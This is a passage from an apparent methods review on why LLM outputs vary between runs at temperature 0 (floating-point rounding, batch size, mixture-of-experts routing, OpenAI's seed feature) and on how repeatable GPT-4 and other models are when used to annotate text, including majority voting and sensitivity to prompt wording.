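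Real shifts can be much larger than 0.002. Neighbouring BF16 numbers near 5 are about 0.03 apart, so the format cannot distinguish 5.001 from 5.000. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) records a case in which one logit moved from 24.625 to 24.5 between runs and two tokens swapped ranks. Those values are neighbours in BF16, so the smallest possible change was enough to reorder the tokens. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, a lead of about 0.125 in logits, but in another run "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

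Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, looked at token probabilities in four open models and found the same pattern. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably between runs, and those close to 0 or 1 hardly varied at all. The softmax formula explains most of this. If one logit shifts by a small amount $\delta$, the probability *p* of its token changes by about

$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta$$

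which is $0.25\,\delta$ at a probability of 0.5 but only about $0.01\,\delta$ at 0.99. Labels that change between runs are therefore not a random sample of a study's items. They come mostly from items on which the model was close to undecided at some point in its answer.

### From one token to a different answer

A model generates each token from all the text before it, including its own earlier tokens, so once two runs differ in one token, they are continuing different texts. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) ran 350 requests through an open model one at a time, then repeated them on a busy server and compared the first 512 tokens of each answer. The two answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, then quickly diverged.

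Long answers also have more places where a near tie can occur. If every token had a one in 1,000 chance of changing between runs, a one-token label would change in 0.1% of runs, but a 500-token answer would have at least one change in about 39% of runs. Actual chances vary greatly from token to token, so these figures only illustrate the effect of length.

The position of the label also affects repeatability. In the study-goal example, the model discussed the conversation first and gave its score at the end, so a changed word early in the discussion could lead to a different score. A score given first is more repeatable because later changes in the explanation cannot affect it.

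### One thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab ran the clearest test of the batch explanation. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the physicist's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. Most of the 80 versions must have diverged later, at other points where the most likely tokens had nearly equal probabilities.

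The lab then replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The experiment covers one prompt and one model, but the variation disappeared when the lab changed the suspected cause, and that is much stronger evidence than a correlation between load and output.

Fixing the order makes generation slower, because kernels can no longer use the fastest method for each batch. In a separate test with a smaller model, the lab's server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts with its normal settings. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42.

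Gond and colleagues found a similar slowdown on a server handling 11 requests at once. When one request required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and speed fell from 931 to about 415 tokens per second. More recently, Xin and colleagues greatly reduced the slowdown by keeping the fast kernels but fixing the choice among them in advance. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into two popular serving programs. People who run their own models can use these methods, but customers of OpenAI's API cannot choose its kernels.

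### The explanation from parallel threads

Before the lab's post, a different explanation was common. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, admits having believed it "like many others". This explanation also starts with rounding, but says the changing order of additions is due to timing inside the GPU. Thousands of threads work in parallel, and if each adds its result to a running total as soon as it finishes, the order depends on which one finishes first. Yuan and colleagues describe the problem in roughly these terms, and the lab quotes their passage as an example of the view it disputes.

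The lab objects that the calculations behind a model's output rarely work this way. Kernels usually combine partial results in a fixed order, even when the threads finish in a different order. When the lab multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was bit-for-bit identical.

On a server with no other users, repeating the same request would still give varying outputs if thread timing were responsible, but would give the same output every time if batch size were.

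Qi and colleagues ran this kind of test with a small Qwen3 model, processing one request at a time on an Nvidia H100. With the default attention software, repeated runs produced two or three different texts. When they turned that software off, the outputs became identical. The lab's claim that a model's calculations always repeat exactly for the same set of requests is therefore too general. Qi and colleagues did not establish whether thread timing caused the variation, and they note that finding the mechanism would take evidence from inside the kernels. Batch size accounts for the variation in the Feynman experiment, but other servers may have more than one source.

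### The mixture-of-experts hypothesis

In August 2023, two years before the lab's experiment, the developer Sherman Chann proposed an explanation specific to GPT-4 in a blog post titled *Non-determinism in GPT-4 is caused by Sparse MoE*. In a mixture of experts (MoE) model, some layers contain many alternative subnetworks, called experts. A router sends each token to only one or a few of them, so the model can be very large without using all of its weights on every token.

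The argument relies on a passage in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues, 2023). In many sparse mixture-of-experts models, each expert can accept only a limited number of tokens from a group. Tokens from different requests in the same group compete for places, and a token whose expert is full may go to another expert or skip the layer. The model is then "no longer deterministic at the sequence-level, but only at the batch-level". One user's output could therefore depend on the content of other users' requests as well as their number.

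This would differ from rounding because sending a token to another expert changes the calculation itself, so the logits could change much more. Batch-invariant kernels would not fix it. Xin and colleagues state that their method assumes each output is mathematically a function of its own input, which would not be true if tokens competed for places.

As evidence, Chann reported that repeated calls to GPT-4 at temperature 0 gave more varied outputs than calls to most other OpenAI models. This fits the hypothesis, but GPT-4's outputs could also have varied more because its answers were longer, it had more near ties between candidate tokens, or it ran on more GPUs. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, token probabilities tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two.

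There are also reasons to doubt that the design alone would have this effect. Puigcerver and colleagues limit their statement to models whose experts have a fixed capacity, and their experiments were on images. Other mixture-of-experts models avoid overflow by making enough room for every token. *MegaBlocks* (2022) reports that this change also improved the quality of a language model, so developers have a reason to make it apart from repeatability. The Qwen3 model in the Feynman experiment is a sparse mixture of experts, and it gave 1,000 identical answers once the order of addition was fixed.

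The mixture-of-experts design could still explain GPT-4's variation, but studies that give it as the reason are repeating a plausible conjecture. OpenAI did not publish the model's architecture, so outsiders do not know for certain whether it used experts, and if it did, whether their capacity was limited or whether tokens from different customers shared a group.

### What the seed and the system fingerprint promised

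In November 2023, OpenAI made two additions to its API to address repeatability. *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (OpenAI, 2023) describes them as a beta feature for gpt-4-1106-preview and one GPT-3.5 model, and does not list earlier GPT-4 versions as supported.

The first addition was the seed, a number the user sends with each request. OpenAI promised a "best effort" to return the same result for the same seed and settings, but stated that "Determinism is not guaranteed". A seed makes random draws repeatable, which helps at higher temperatures. At temperature 0 there should be no random draws, and a seed does not prevent shifts in the logits.

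OpenAI's server returns a system fingerprint with each output. It identifies the combination of model weights, infrastructure and other settings that produced the output, and OpenAI expected it to change a few times a year. If the fingerprint changes during a study, the later labels may come from a different setup. OpenAI says the same in its *Advanced usage* guide and promises only "(mostly) deterministic" outputs. A matching fingerprint is weaker evidence that the conditions were the same, because OpenAI's description doesn't suggest that it records the load or the batch size.

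In OpenAI's own demonstration, GPT-3.5 produced four different texts from five identical requests for a short news item about a journey to Mars. The temperature was 0, the seed was 123 and the fingerprint was the same every time. Four of the outputs began "NASA's Perseverance rover successfully lands on Mars" and differed only near the end. The other diverged at the capital R in "Rover" and became a headline followed by a separate paragraph, with 113 tokens instead of 72 to 81.

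OpenAI concluded that the seed had made the results much more consistent, because five earlier outputs without a seed had differed more. But the earlier requests also used a temperature of 0.7 instead of 0. Lowering the temperature would have made the outputs more alike by itself, so the comparison cannot show that the seed had any effect.

Microsoft, which offered the same feature on Azure, warns more directly in its documentation that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match, and that requests with a higher limit on output length are generally less repeatable. One would expect longer outputs to vary more if each additional token is another chance for a near tie.

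### How much of this applies to GPT-4

Floating-point rounding affects every model that runs on ordinary hardware, and there is direct evidence that logits vary on OpenAI's servers. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found that OpenAI's API could return several sets of token probabilities for the same query. They suggested that copies of the model might be running on different hardware. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1, a later model, over two weeks and found that the log-probabilities for the first token of the reply fluctuated around stable averages. Because this was the first token, earlier differences in the reply cannot explain the variation.

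The cause has only been inferred for GPT-4. Varying batch sizes are a likely cause, since a commercial service handles many requests at once, but routing between different machines could produce similar shifts. Researchers outside OpenAI could not hold the load constant or replace the kernels, so they could not repeat the test that confirmed the cause for Qwen3. The figure of 80 texts in 1,000 runs cannot be applied to GPT-4, because it depends on the model, the prompt, the length of the answer and the server. Measuring how often the labels change in an annotation task requires repeated runs of that task.

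OpenAI's API can return log-probabilities for the most likely tokens at each position, so a researcher could find the items on which the two most likely labels were nearly tied and rerun those first. Fu and colleagues propose that log-probabilities from a single run may be enough to estimate how much outputs will vary. Checking for near ties works best if the model writes the label first. If the label follows a long explanation, the model may give its label a probability close to 1 in every run and still give different labels, because the near tie was in the explanation.

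## Repeated-run experiments: how often the output changes

When researchers ran the same prompts several times, GPT-4 and GPT-4o changed their answers on from almost none of the items to half of them, depending on the task, the model, the temperature, the length of the output and how the researchers counted changes.

### Ten runs at temperature 0

Atil and colleagues ran the broadest test. They gave five models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three open models) eight sets of 100 to 282 multiple-choice questions. They ran each set ten times on each model, at temperature 0 with a fixed seed.

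Their measure is the total agreement rate (TAR), the share of questions on which all *N* runs agree. If $x_{ij}$ is the output for question *i* in run *j*, and there are *n* questions, then

$$\text{TAR@}N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[x_{i1}=x_{i2}=\dots=x_{iN}]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if all the outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. TARr@N compares the raw text, so one different comma is a disagreement. TARa@N compares only the answers that a program extracts from the text. With three or five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o had these results:

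| Question set | TARa@10 | TARr@10 | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation (does a route end where it began?) | 99.6% | 46.0% | 98.8% |
| Logical deduction (order of three objects) | 99.6% | 36.8% | 100% |
| Humorous edits of band and film names | 95.2% | 0% | 90.8% |
| Public relations | 92.7% | 37.3% | 76.4% |
| European history | 81.2% | 9.1% | 81.5% |
| Professional accounting | 66.7% | 4.6% | 74.5% |
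| Geometric shapes from drawing code | 63.2% | 0% | 68.4% |
| College mathematics | 50.0% | 0% | 69.0% |

One answer in 250 changed on navigation. Half changed on college mathematics, where no question received the same text in all ten runs. Answers were much more stable than wording on the humorous names, where GPT-4o nearly always chose the same option but never produced the same full text in all ten runs.

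A single deviating run makes a question count as unstable, so TAR tends to fall as the number of runs rises. If a model gives its usual answer 99% of the time, two runs agree on about 98% of the questions, but ten runs all agree on only about 90%. TARa@10 is therefore not directly comparable with agreement between two runs.

Atil and colleagues also report a best possible accuracy, which counts a question as right if any of the ten runs got it right, and a worst possible accuracy, which counts it only if all ten did. For GPT-4o on the 100 mathematics questions, these were 88% and 44%. So GPT-4o was always right on 44 questions, sometimes right on another 44 and never right on 12. Its answer stayed the same on 50 questions, so it must have given the same wrong answer every time on six of them.

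Whole-run accuracy varied much less than the gap between 88% and 44%, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. If each of the 44 undecided questions were a coin flip, accuracy would have a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and the best and worst of ten runs would typically be about 10 points apart. Atil and colleagues found differences of 5 to 15 points between actual runs on some tasks.

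Some of the measured variation may come from the program that extracts the answers, which Atil and colleagues say contains many hard-coded rules. For GPT-3.5 on the humorous names without worked examples, the published TARr (97.2%) is higher than the TARa (95.6%), which should be impossible because identical texts contain identical answers.

Longer outputs were less consistent across runs, in both wording and answers. Each extra token is another chance for a near tie between candidate tokens, but hard questions also tend to need longer answers, so the correlation doesn't show that a shorter answer to the same question would be more stable. Atil and colleagues suggest limiting how many tokens a model may generate. For annotation, it is safer to ask for the label alone, because a limit can cut off the output before the label appears.

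Hosting made a large difference to repeatability for at least one model, Llama 3 8B. Through a commercial service, it gave the same answer in all ten runs on only 22% of the mathematics questions. When Atıl and colleagues ran it on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its outputs were deterministic. The title of the version published in December 2025, *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (Atıl, Aykent and colleagues, 2025), accordingly limits the finding to hosted systems.

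A multiple-choice question resembles a classification task in that the model picks one option from a fixed list. But a mathematics question has one right answer that takes several steps to reach, so the answer can change because a step went differently. Deciding whether "sorry" is an apology takes hardly any steps, and a change is more likely to mean that the utterance lies between two categories. Annotation prompts also usually ask for a short output. The 50% for mathematics is therefore not an estimate of what a linguist should expect. The choice of a humorous name is probably the closest of the eight sets to a linguistic judgment, and its TARa was 95.2%.

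### Annotation with short, fixed labels

In *Large Language Models as Financial Data Annotators*, Aguda, Siddagangappa and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 label the relation between two highlighted phrases in a sentence from a company's financial filings. One sentence gives the date the Mississippi Power Company was incorporated, then the date it gained permission to do business in Mississippi. Only the second date is highlighted, so the right label is "no/other relation", not "formed on".

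GPT-4 labelled 3,598 such items twice with each of six prompts. Kappa between the two runs was 0.95 to 0.97 at temperature 0.2 and 0.93 to 0.96 at temperature 0.7. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the share of labels that changed:

$$1 - p_o = (1-\kappa)(1-p_e)$$

The share of labels that changed between runs is at most $1-\kappa$, so a kappa of 0.95 means at most 5% changed. Raising the temperature made little difference, which suggests that GPT-4 gave one label a much higher probability than the others on most items. The outputs were also short, averaging 17 tokens.

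*Classification performance and reproducibility of GPT-4 omni for information extraction* (Wulcan, Jacques and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o on the medical records of 250 cats. For each record, the model judged whether the text mentioned each of six current or recent signs of bowel disease, such as vomiting and weight loss. Across five runs, the median kappa between two runs was 0.98 at temperature 0, 0.96 at 0.5 and 0.93 at 1. The published counts imply that GPT-4o answered "true" to about 14% of the 1,500 questions. By the formula above, about seven answers changed between two runs at temperature 0 and about 26 at temperature 1. Wulcan and colleagues conclude that one run is enough at temperature 0, which is reasonable for this task.

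They also concluded that GPT-4o was more reproducible than people, because the median kappa between their five human readers (three veterinary students and two veterinarians) was 0.80. But that figure measures agreement between different people, while the 0.98 measures one model's agreement with itself. A closer human equivalent would be one person labelling the same records twice.

In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), three recent models each annotated ancient myths ten times in fresh sessions, and a human expert annotated each myth three times. The expert waited between five weeks and ten months before repeating a text, to limit memory effects, while the models' runs followed one another almost immediately. The study therefore treats the expert's consistency and the models' consistency as different kinds of reliability. A person's understanding of a category can shift over ten months,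 whereas a fixed model starts each session afresh.

Repeatability was also high in a task with many more categories. Von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?*, used GPT-4o at temperature 0 to sort 5,072 German answers about why people take part in a survey. The 22 categories included curiosity, duty and payment. With every prompt, two runs had an intraclass correlation of 0.99.

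That coefficient is an odd choice here because it is meant for numerical scores. These categories have no order, so its value depends on how the researcher numbers them. A switch between categories 1 and 2 lowers it less than a switch between 1 and 22. The 0.99 indicates that the numerical changes were few or small, but it can't be used to calculate the share of labels that changed.

The two open models in the same study ran locally. Mistral NeMo gave identical output in both runs, but the small Llama 3.2 model reached only 0.94 to 0.95. Running a model locally at temperature 0 doesn't guarantee repeatability either, although Atil and colleagues did get repeatable output from Llama 3 8B this way.

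### Labels that need more interpretation

Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025), in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, studied the labelling of cognitive distortions, which are habits of biased thinking, such as assuming that a friend who didn't say hello must find you annoying. They used 2,530 texts by people describing their problems. In the original data set, two human annotators agreed on only 33.7% of the texts that both labelled.

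Sharma and colleagues ran GPT-4 and GPT-4o five times at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7. One of their prompts asked for the dominant distortion and, if needed, a second one. With that prompt, Fleiss's kappa between the five runs was as follows for four of the labels and for the average of all 11:

| Label | GPT-4 at temperature 0.5 | GPT-4 at temperature 0.7 | GPT-4o at temperature 0.5 | GPT-4o at temperature 0.7 |
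|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Mind reading | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Emotional reasoning | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Mental filter (seeing only the negative) | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Average of all labels | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

GPT-4 and GPT-4o were both very consistent about whether a text contained any distortion, but much less consistent about which distortion it was. The newer GPT-4o was less stable than GPT-4. The average alone would not show that "mental filter" was close to unusable with GPT-4o at 0.7.

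The higher temperatures explain only part of the difference from the veterinary records. GPT-4o's average kappa of 0.63 at temperature 0.5 is far below the 0.96 that Wulcan and colleagues measured with the same model name and temperature. A high temperature also does not always mean low agreement. In *TRACES* (2026), GPT-4o-mini labelled reasoning steps five times at temperature 1 and reached a kappa of 0.78.

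Sharma and colleagues deliberately avoided temperature 0, arguing that agreement there would be trivial because the software always takes the most probable label, however small its lead. Atil and colleagues' results show that runs at temperature 0 do not always agree, but the argument has some merit. Runs at temperature 0 measure how much a data set would change if someone produced it again, while runs at a higher temperature give a better idea of how much probability the model assigns to each label.

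A model may consistently choose a label that another model does not. One text came from a mother whose five-year-old said she was hearing voices. When prompted for the dominant distortion at temperature 0.5, GPT-4 labelled the text "personalization" (taking undue responsibility for events) in all five runs, while GPT-4o answered "no distortion" in all five. These answers contradict each other, so at least one model gave the same wrong answer every time.

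*Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026) reports the same pattern on a larger scale. Several models each applied category systems to texts three times. Krippendorff's alpha between runs of the same model averaged 0.76 to 0.92 when each model used its own categories, and about 0.84 for GPT-4.1. Between different models it was only 0.66 to 0.72. The single-model figures are higher partly because the models left roughly a quarter to two fifths of the passages uncoded, and two runs that both assign nothing count as agreeing.

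### Finding doubtful labels by repetition

If labels change mainly where a model is undecided, a researcher can use the changes to find difficult items. Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023), in *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, turned this into a consistency score. They had GPT-4 label each text at least seven times at temperature 0.6, and took the most common label as the result. With *l* runs that give the labels $C_1$ to $C_l$, the score is the share of runs that gave this label:

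$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l}\mathbf{1}[C_i = C_{\text{mode}}]$$

If GPT-4 labels a Cold War document as being about military matters in five of seven runs, the document's consistency score is 5/7, or 0.71. Pangakis and colleagues found that 85.1% of the texts had a score of 1. Accuracy on these texts was 19.4 percentage points higher than on the others, so a score below 1 indicated that GPT-4 was more likely to have mislabelled the text.

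It does not find most of the errors, however. Suppose that overall accuracy is 85%, which is close to the average for their tasks. The 19.4-point gap then implies an accuracy of about 88% on fully consistent texts and 68% on the rest:

| | Texts | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same label in every run | 851 | about 103 |
| Label changed at least once | 149 | about 47 |
| Total | 1,000 | about 150 |

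A researcher who reviewed only the 149 inconsistent texts, 15% of the material, would find about twice as many errors as in a random sample of the same size, but would still miss just over two thirds of all the errors.

Seven runs also won't reveal every text on which GPT-4's label can change. If GPT-4 has a 90% chance of giving a text a certain label, there is a 48% chance that all seven runs will give that label.

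Sharma and colleagues kept a label only if it appeared in at least four of the five runs, because they considered a simple majority too weak. A label that appears in half of the runs on average has a 50% chance of appearing at least three times in five runs, but only a 19% chance of appearing at least four times. If no label met the four-run threshold, they put the text into a category such as "not sure which distortion".

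Before comparing sets of labels, they removed the texts that either prompt had left in one of these categories. This removed about 6% of the texts for GPT-4 at temperature 0.5 and 25% for GPT-4o at 0.7. Such a filter is useful for building training data, but any accuracy computed afterwards applies only to the easier texts that remain. A corpus study that drops the difficult texts may lose the uses of language it set out to examine.

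### Majority voting

Repetition can also improve the labels. Reiss (2023), in *Testing the Reliability of ChatGPT for Text Annotation and Classification*, tested this with the older gpt-3.5-turbo because he had no API access to GPT-4. The model had to decide whether each of 234 German website texts was news. Ten prompts, two temperatures and ten repetitions brought the total to 46,800 requests.

At temperature 0.25, Krippendorff's alpha between repetitions was above 0.9. Alpha between labels from temperature 0.25 and labels from temperature 1 was 0.75, and it rose to 0.91 when Reiss took the majority of ten runs at each temperature. He recommended using a majority of at least three runs and still checking the result against human labels. In a very limited test through the chat website, GPT-4 was much more consistent on some of the worst prompts, though not perfectly consistent.

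Simple probability explains why majority voting improves repeatability. Suppose the model gives one of two labels 70% of the time. Two single runs then agree 58% of the time. A majority of five runs gives the more frequent label 84% of the time, so two such majorities agree 73% of the time. If the more frequent label is wrong, voting lowers the chance of getting the correct label from 30% to 16%. If the model gives each label half the time, voting does not improve repeatability, however many runs are used.

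When the output is a one-word label, voting over many runs approaches the label that a single run at temperature 0 would produce. Pangakis and colleagues nevertheless state in a footnote, without giving figures, that repeated labelling gave better results than a single run at temperature 0. One possible reason is that an output can include reasoning as well as a label. Many different lines of reasoning may lead to the same label, and voting adds up their probabilities, whereas a single run at temperature 0 follows only one line.

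*Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (Ruder, Uusberg and Sirts, 2025) reports a much larger benefit. An appraisal is a person's judgment of an event, for example how sudden or pleasant it was. The people who wrote 1,200 short descriptions had rated their own experiences on 21 appraisal scales from 1 to 5. GPT-4 and five human readers per text then tried to guess those ratings.

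Ruder and colleagues first tested repeatability on 108 of the descriptions, with five runs at temperature 0.7. The correlation between runs averaged 0.87, ranging from 0.67 for how much attention the event required to 0.97 for pleasantness. They measured accuracy by the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared distance from the writer's own rating, so lower is better:

| | GPT-4 | Human readers |
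|---|---|---|
| Average error of five separate ratings | 1.61 | 1.57 |
| Error of the majority rating | 1.12 | 0.99 |
| Texts and scales with a tie | 9% | 22% |

If there was no clear majority, they used the rating from the first run. When they asked GPT-4 how confident it was and gave more weight to confident ratings, the error rose slightly to 1.15.

In a separate single run with a slightly different prompt, GPT-4's error was 1.45, lower than the average human reader's 1.57, so it did well as a replacement for one reader. But five readers together did better than five GPT-4 runs together. Comparing the error of GPT-4's majority rating (1.12) with that of individual readers (1.57) would give the model an unfair advantage.

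The size of GPT-4's improvement is hard to explain. In the repeatability test, two runs typically differed by 0.61 points. If the runs in the main experiment varied by the same amount, random variation would contribute only about 0.19 to a mean squared error of about 2.6. Removing all of it by averaging would lower the error from 1.61 to about 1.55. Majority voting differs from averaging, but to reach 1.12 it would have to discard almost exactly the ratings furthest from the writer's. Either the runs varied much more in the main experiment, or something besides voting contributed to the gain. Other researchers would need to test the method on their own data before counting on a 30% reduction in error.

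### Repeatability and correctness

A model can change many labels while its accuracy hardly moves. Suppose that GPT-4 has to decide whether each of 1,000 utterances contains an apology. Its label never changes on 950 of them, and on the other 50 it is a coin flip. Two runs agree on the 950 and, on average, on half of the 50:

$$\frac{950 + 25}{1000} = 97.5\%$$

The number of coin flips that come out right in one run has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 3.5$, or about 0.35 percentage points of accuracy. If 855 of the 950 stable labels are right, a typical run scores about 88%. One run might score 87.8% and the next 88.3%, even though they label 25 utterances differently. Aguda and colleagues found similarly small differences in accuracy between GPT-4's two runs at temperature 0.2, never more than half a point with any prompt.

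Whether those 25 changes matter depends on how the labels are used. They have little effect on overall accuracy, but they may all involve a rare category. If only 40 of the 950 stable utterances are labelled "apology", a run will produce about 65 apologies in total, with a standard deviation of 3.5. A linguist who studies the apologies one by one will have a noticeably different collection after each run.

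Low repeatability limits accuracy. When two runs give different labels to an item that has one correct label, at least one of the labels is wrong. If the runs agree on a share *A* of the items, their average accuracy can't exceed $(1+A)/2$, so runs that agree on 80% of the items are at most 90% accurate on average.

High repeatability does not guarantee high accuracy. GPT-4's kappa between runs on the financial sentences was about 0.96, but it matched the experts on only 58% to 65% of the items, depending on the prompt. In Atil and colleagues' mathematics test with worked examples, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer all ten times on 89% of the questions, compared with 50% for GPT-4o, but its median accuracy was only 38%, compared with 69% for GPT-4o.

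Sharma and colleagues argue that reliability is a necessary first step where no correct labels exist. They also trained small classifiers on GPT-4's labels, which scored higher than classifiers trained on the original human labels. But each classifier was tested on the same kind of labels it was trained on, so the higher scores show only that GPT-4's labels were easier to predict. Labels that followed a simple but mistaken rule would be easier to predict too. Three psychology experts compared the two sets of labels on 101 texts where the sets differed, and showed no clear preference for either. Agreement among the experts was low (kappa 0.20), so the comparison could not settle which labels were better.

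For two of the cat records, GPT-4o gave the same answer in every run but was probably right about only one. In the first, the owner had found a "spit-up phenobarbital pill on the ground". GPT-4o answered that the cat had been vomiting, and all five human readers disagreed. The second record listed a weight of 20.5 pounds in November 2000 and 16.5 pounds the following June. GPT-4o reported weight loss, but three of the five readers did not, probably because they had overlooked the figures. Because GPT-4o was equally consistent about both cats, only reading the records shows which answer was probably wrong.

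## What happens when the prompt or the model version changes

A label that stays the same on every run can still depend on the prompt's wording and the model version. Rewording an instruction changes the model's input, which can shift the logits much more than rounding does. Suppose the logit for "specific" is two points higher than the logit for "vague" under one wording and two points lower under another. Each prompt would give the same label on all ten of ten runs, but the two prompts would give opposite labels.

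### Twenty wordings of the same instruction

*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (Liu, 2026) uses the term inter-prompt reliability for the stability of labels across prompts with the same meaning but different wording. Liu wrote 20 versions of a standard instruction for each of two tasks, ten formal and concise and ten conversational. The versions differ in sentence structure, length and phrase order but keep the same labels and formatting. GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of GPT-4o, and the open model Llama 3.1 8B then labelled the same items with every version at temperature 0.

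The first task, which Liu classes as interpretive, was to sort 500 questions by the kind of answer they call for: number, location, person, description, entity or abbreviation. The second, which Liu classes as factual, was to rate 1,200 statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact on a six-step scale from "true" to "pants on fire".

For prompts *i* and *j* and *N* items, the pairwise agreement rate is the share of items that get the same label from both:

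$$\text{PAR}_{i,j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[p_i(x)=p_j(x)]$$

Liu averages this over all 190 pairs of prompts. It is raw agreement, with no correction for chance.

On the question task, GPT-4o mini's average agreement between prompts was about 0.71, so two researchers who phrased the instruction differently would typically get different labels for about 145 of the 500 questions. Accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% for GPT-4o mini and from 39.2% to 75.6% for Llama, depending on the prompt. GPT-4o mini did best when instructed to "identify the type of answer the question is expecting". It did worst with a prompt that described someone asking the question and continued "what kind of answer are they expecting". The two prompts seem to mean the same thing, but a researcher who tried only one of them would have judged the model either fairly good or poor.

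The example prompts for this task list the six category names without defining them, so the model has to infer the boundary between "entity" and "description". A full codebook might make the annotations less sensitive to the prompt's wording, but Liu did not test that.

For the PolitiFact ratings, Liu first measured agreement with a score that gives partial credit for near misses. The score is 1 minus the distance between two ratings, taken as a share of the longest possible distance. It varied by only about three percentage points from one pair of prompts to another, and Liu concludes that factual tasks are relatively robust to wording. However, pairs of prompts gave exactly the same label to only 46% to 71% of the statements, which is no better than on the question task. Partial credit keeps the score high despite this disagreement, since even random ratings on six evenly spaced steps would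 score about 0.61.

The spread between pairs of prompts was smaller than on the question task, but this means only that most pairs disagreed to a similar extent. Liu says the model reaches the same wrong answer whatever the wording, which can't be true of most statements if two wordings often give different labels. The PolitiFact prompts also defined every label, so the two tasks differ in more than whether they are factual.

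To reduce this variation, Liu proposes labelling each item with several prompts and keeping the most common label. On the question task, average agreement between the labels GPT-4o mini produced with different groups of prompts rose to nearly 0.9 with five prompts per group and 0.95 with ten. Accuracy with ten prompts was about 9% higher than with one. Groups of ten drawn from the same 20 prompts can overlap, which would account for some of the agreement. Voting over repeated runs of one prompt would have helped much less, because those runs share its wording. Using ten prompts costs ten times as much as using one, and voting can't correct an error that most of the prompts share.

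One person wrote all 20 versions, so prompts by different researchers would probably vary more.

### Repeats, prompts and models in one protocol

The protocol that Camuffo and colleagues published for strategy research in January 2026 measures three kinds of variation separately. *S* is the number of repeated runs with the same prompt and model, *P* the number of paraphrased prompts, and *M* the number of models from different families. Their tests of the first effects mostly used a single pair of business descriptions, A and B, and asked which business was more likely to succeed:

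| What changed | Effect on how often, or with what probability, the model chose A |
|---|---|
| Nothing (100 repeats with GPT-4o) | Probability ranged from 68% to 92% |
| Synonyms | 3 points, not statistically significant |
| Verbs turned into nouns | 17 points |
| Clauses rearranged | 8 to 28 points from the other wordings |
| A founder's viewpoint instead of an investor's | 16 points |
| An environmental activist's viewpoint instead of an investor's | 69 points |
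| The model (six models, 20 choices each) | From 15% to 100% |

The paper's headline figure, a shift of up to 85 points, comes from comparing the activist's viewpoint with the founder's. Changing the viewpoint changes the task, so 28 points is a better estimate of how large a shift rewording alone can cause here. Even a shift of that size need not change the label at temperature 0, since A remained the more probable answer in all 100 repeats.

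The comparison between models used only one pair of texts, so it can't show how often models would disagree across a corpus. Average kappa was 0.026, close to chance, but with repeated choices between the same two texts, kappa can be low even when models behave identically. If two models each choose A at random 85% of the time, they agree on 74.5% of the choices, exactly as often as chance predicts, so their kappa is 0. Camuffo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that kappa is meant for distinct items. They also report that the choice of model decided the outcome in 90% of the annotations. But Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose B 85% of the time, so these two alone would produce a disagreement in 85% of the rounds.

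The answer format and the number of criteria in a prompt can also change a model's judgements. When GPT-4o-mini was asked whether A was better than B, it nearly always answered "no" in a yes/no format, but leaned towards "yes" on a five-point scale and on a scale from 0 to 100. When GPT-4o scored a business plan on ten criteria, its scores on nine of them differed significantly depending on whether the criteria were in one prompt or in ten separate prompts. A linguist who asks for several features in one prompt to save money may therefore get different labels than with one prompt per feature.

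For single labels, the protocol requires at least three prompts with ten runs each on one model, and recommends three to five prompts with 20 runs each on two models. That is 30 to 200 requests per text, or 300,000 to 2 million for 10,000 texts. The researcher combines the labels from each prompt's runs first, then across prompts, then across models. If kappa between prompts or between models is below 0.4, the researcher sends the items to human reviewers or revises the design.

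The repeated runs use a temperature of about 1 so that the variation shows. Once the rules for combining labels are fixed, the protocol also allows a single run at temperature 0 for the final annotation. A team with a small budget could therefore measure the three kinds of variation on a sample and spend the rest on whichever is largest.

### Five models and 69,130 song lyrics

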